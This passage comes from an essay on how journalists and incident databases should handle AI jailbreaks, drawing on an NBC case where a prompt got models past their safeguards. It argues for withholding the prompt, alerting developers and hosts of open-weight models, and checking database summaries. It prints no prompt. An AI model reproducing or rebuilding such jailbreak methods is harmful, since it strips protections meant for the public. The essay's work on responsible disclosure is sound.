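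Journalists can tell developers about a jailbreak without publishing it. NBC told OpenAI privately and tested the rivals' models itself. A rule for journalists could therefore be to leave the prompt out of the story and send it to whoever can fix the flaw. Sending it matters as much as leaving it out, because withholding the prompt from everyone doesn't protect anyone from the people who already have it.

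Even this wouldn't have fully worked for the two open-weight models, because OpenAI couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded. NBC doesn't mention telling the companies that host the models. A reporter can't reasonably be expected to find every host, so warning them would be a good job for a coordinator.

A rule about disclosing "methods" would also be too broad. It is usually best to omit how to get past a model's safeguards, but potential victims often need to know how the crime works. The dating-app studio hired real people to make live video calls, so a call didn't prove that the person sending the messages was real. An article that left this out for safety would make it easier for the studio to fool its customers. Defenders also need the exact details of indicators of compromise.

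A sensible rule would therefore bar publishing the prompt, or any description from which it could be rebuilt, and leave other information, such as model names and failure rates, to the editor's judgement. NBC had a good case for printing the names and rates because it had already alerted OpenAI, and because the public had an interest in knowing which models were unsafe. A reporter who finds a worse jailbreak the day before publication would have a much weaker case.

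Databases need some rules of their own. If a newspaper removes a dangerous detail after publication, a database's full copy of the article will still include it until an editor takes it out. The AI Incident Database also offers its complete contents for download, and nobody can correct the copies people have already downloaded. An editor could check articles for working prompts before copying them, and link to the original when in doubt. Somebody should also compare each summary with its source, particularly if a machine wrote the summary. In the NBC case, this would have caught the claim that the prompt was public.

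A rule for reporting jailbreaks could allow a withheld method to be published later, with regular reviews like those in the rent-fraud example, though guidelines on reporting suicide don't need to. NBC gave its readers a specific reason for withholding the prompt, so someone can later check whether that reason still applies.
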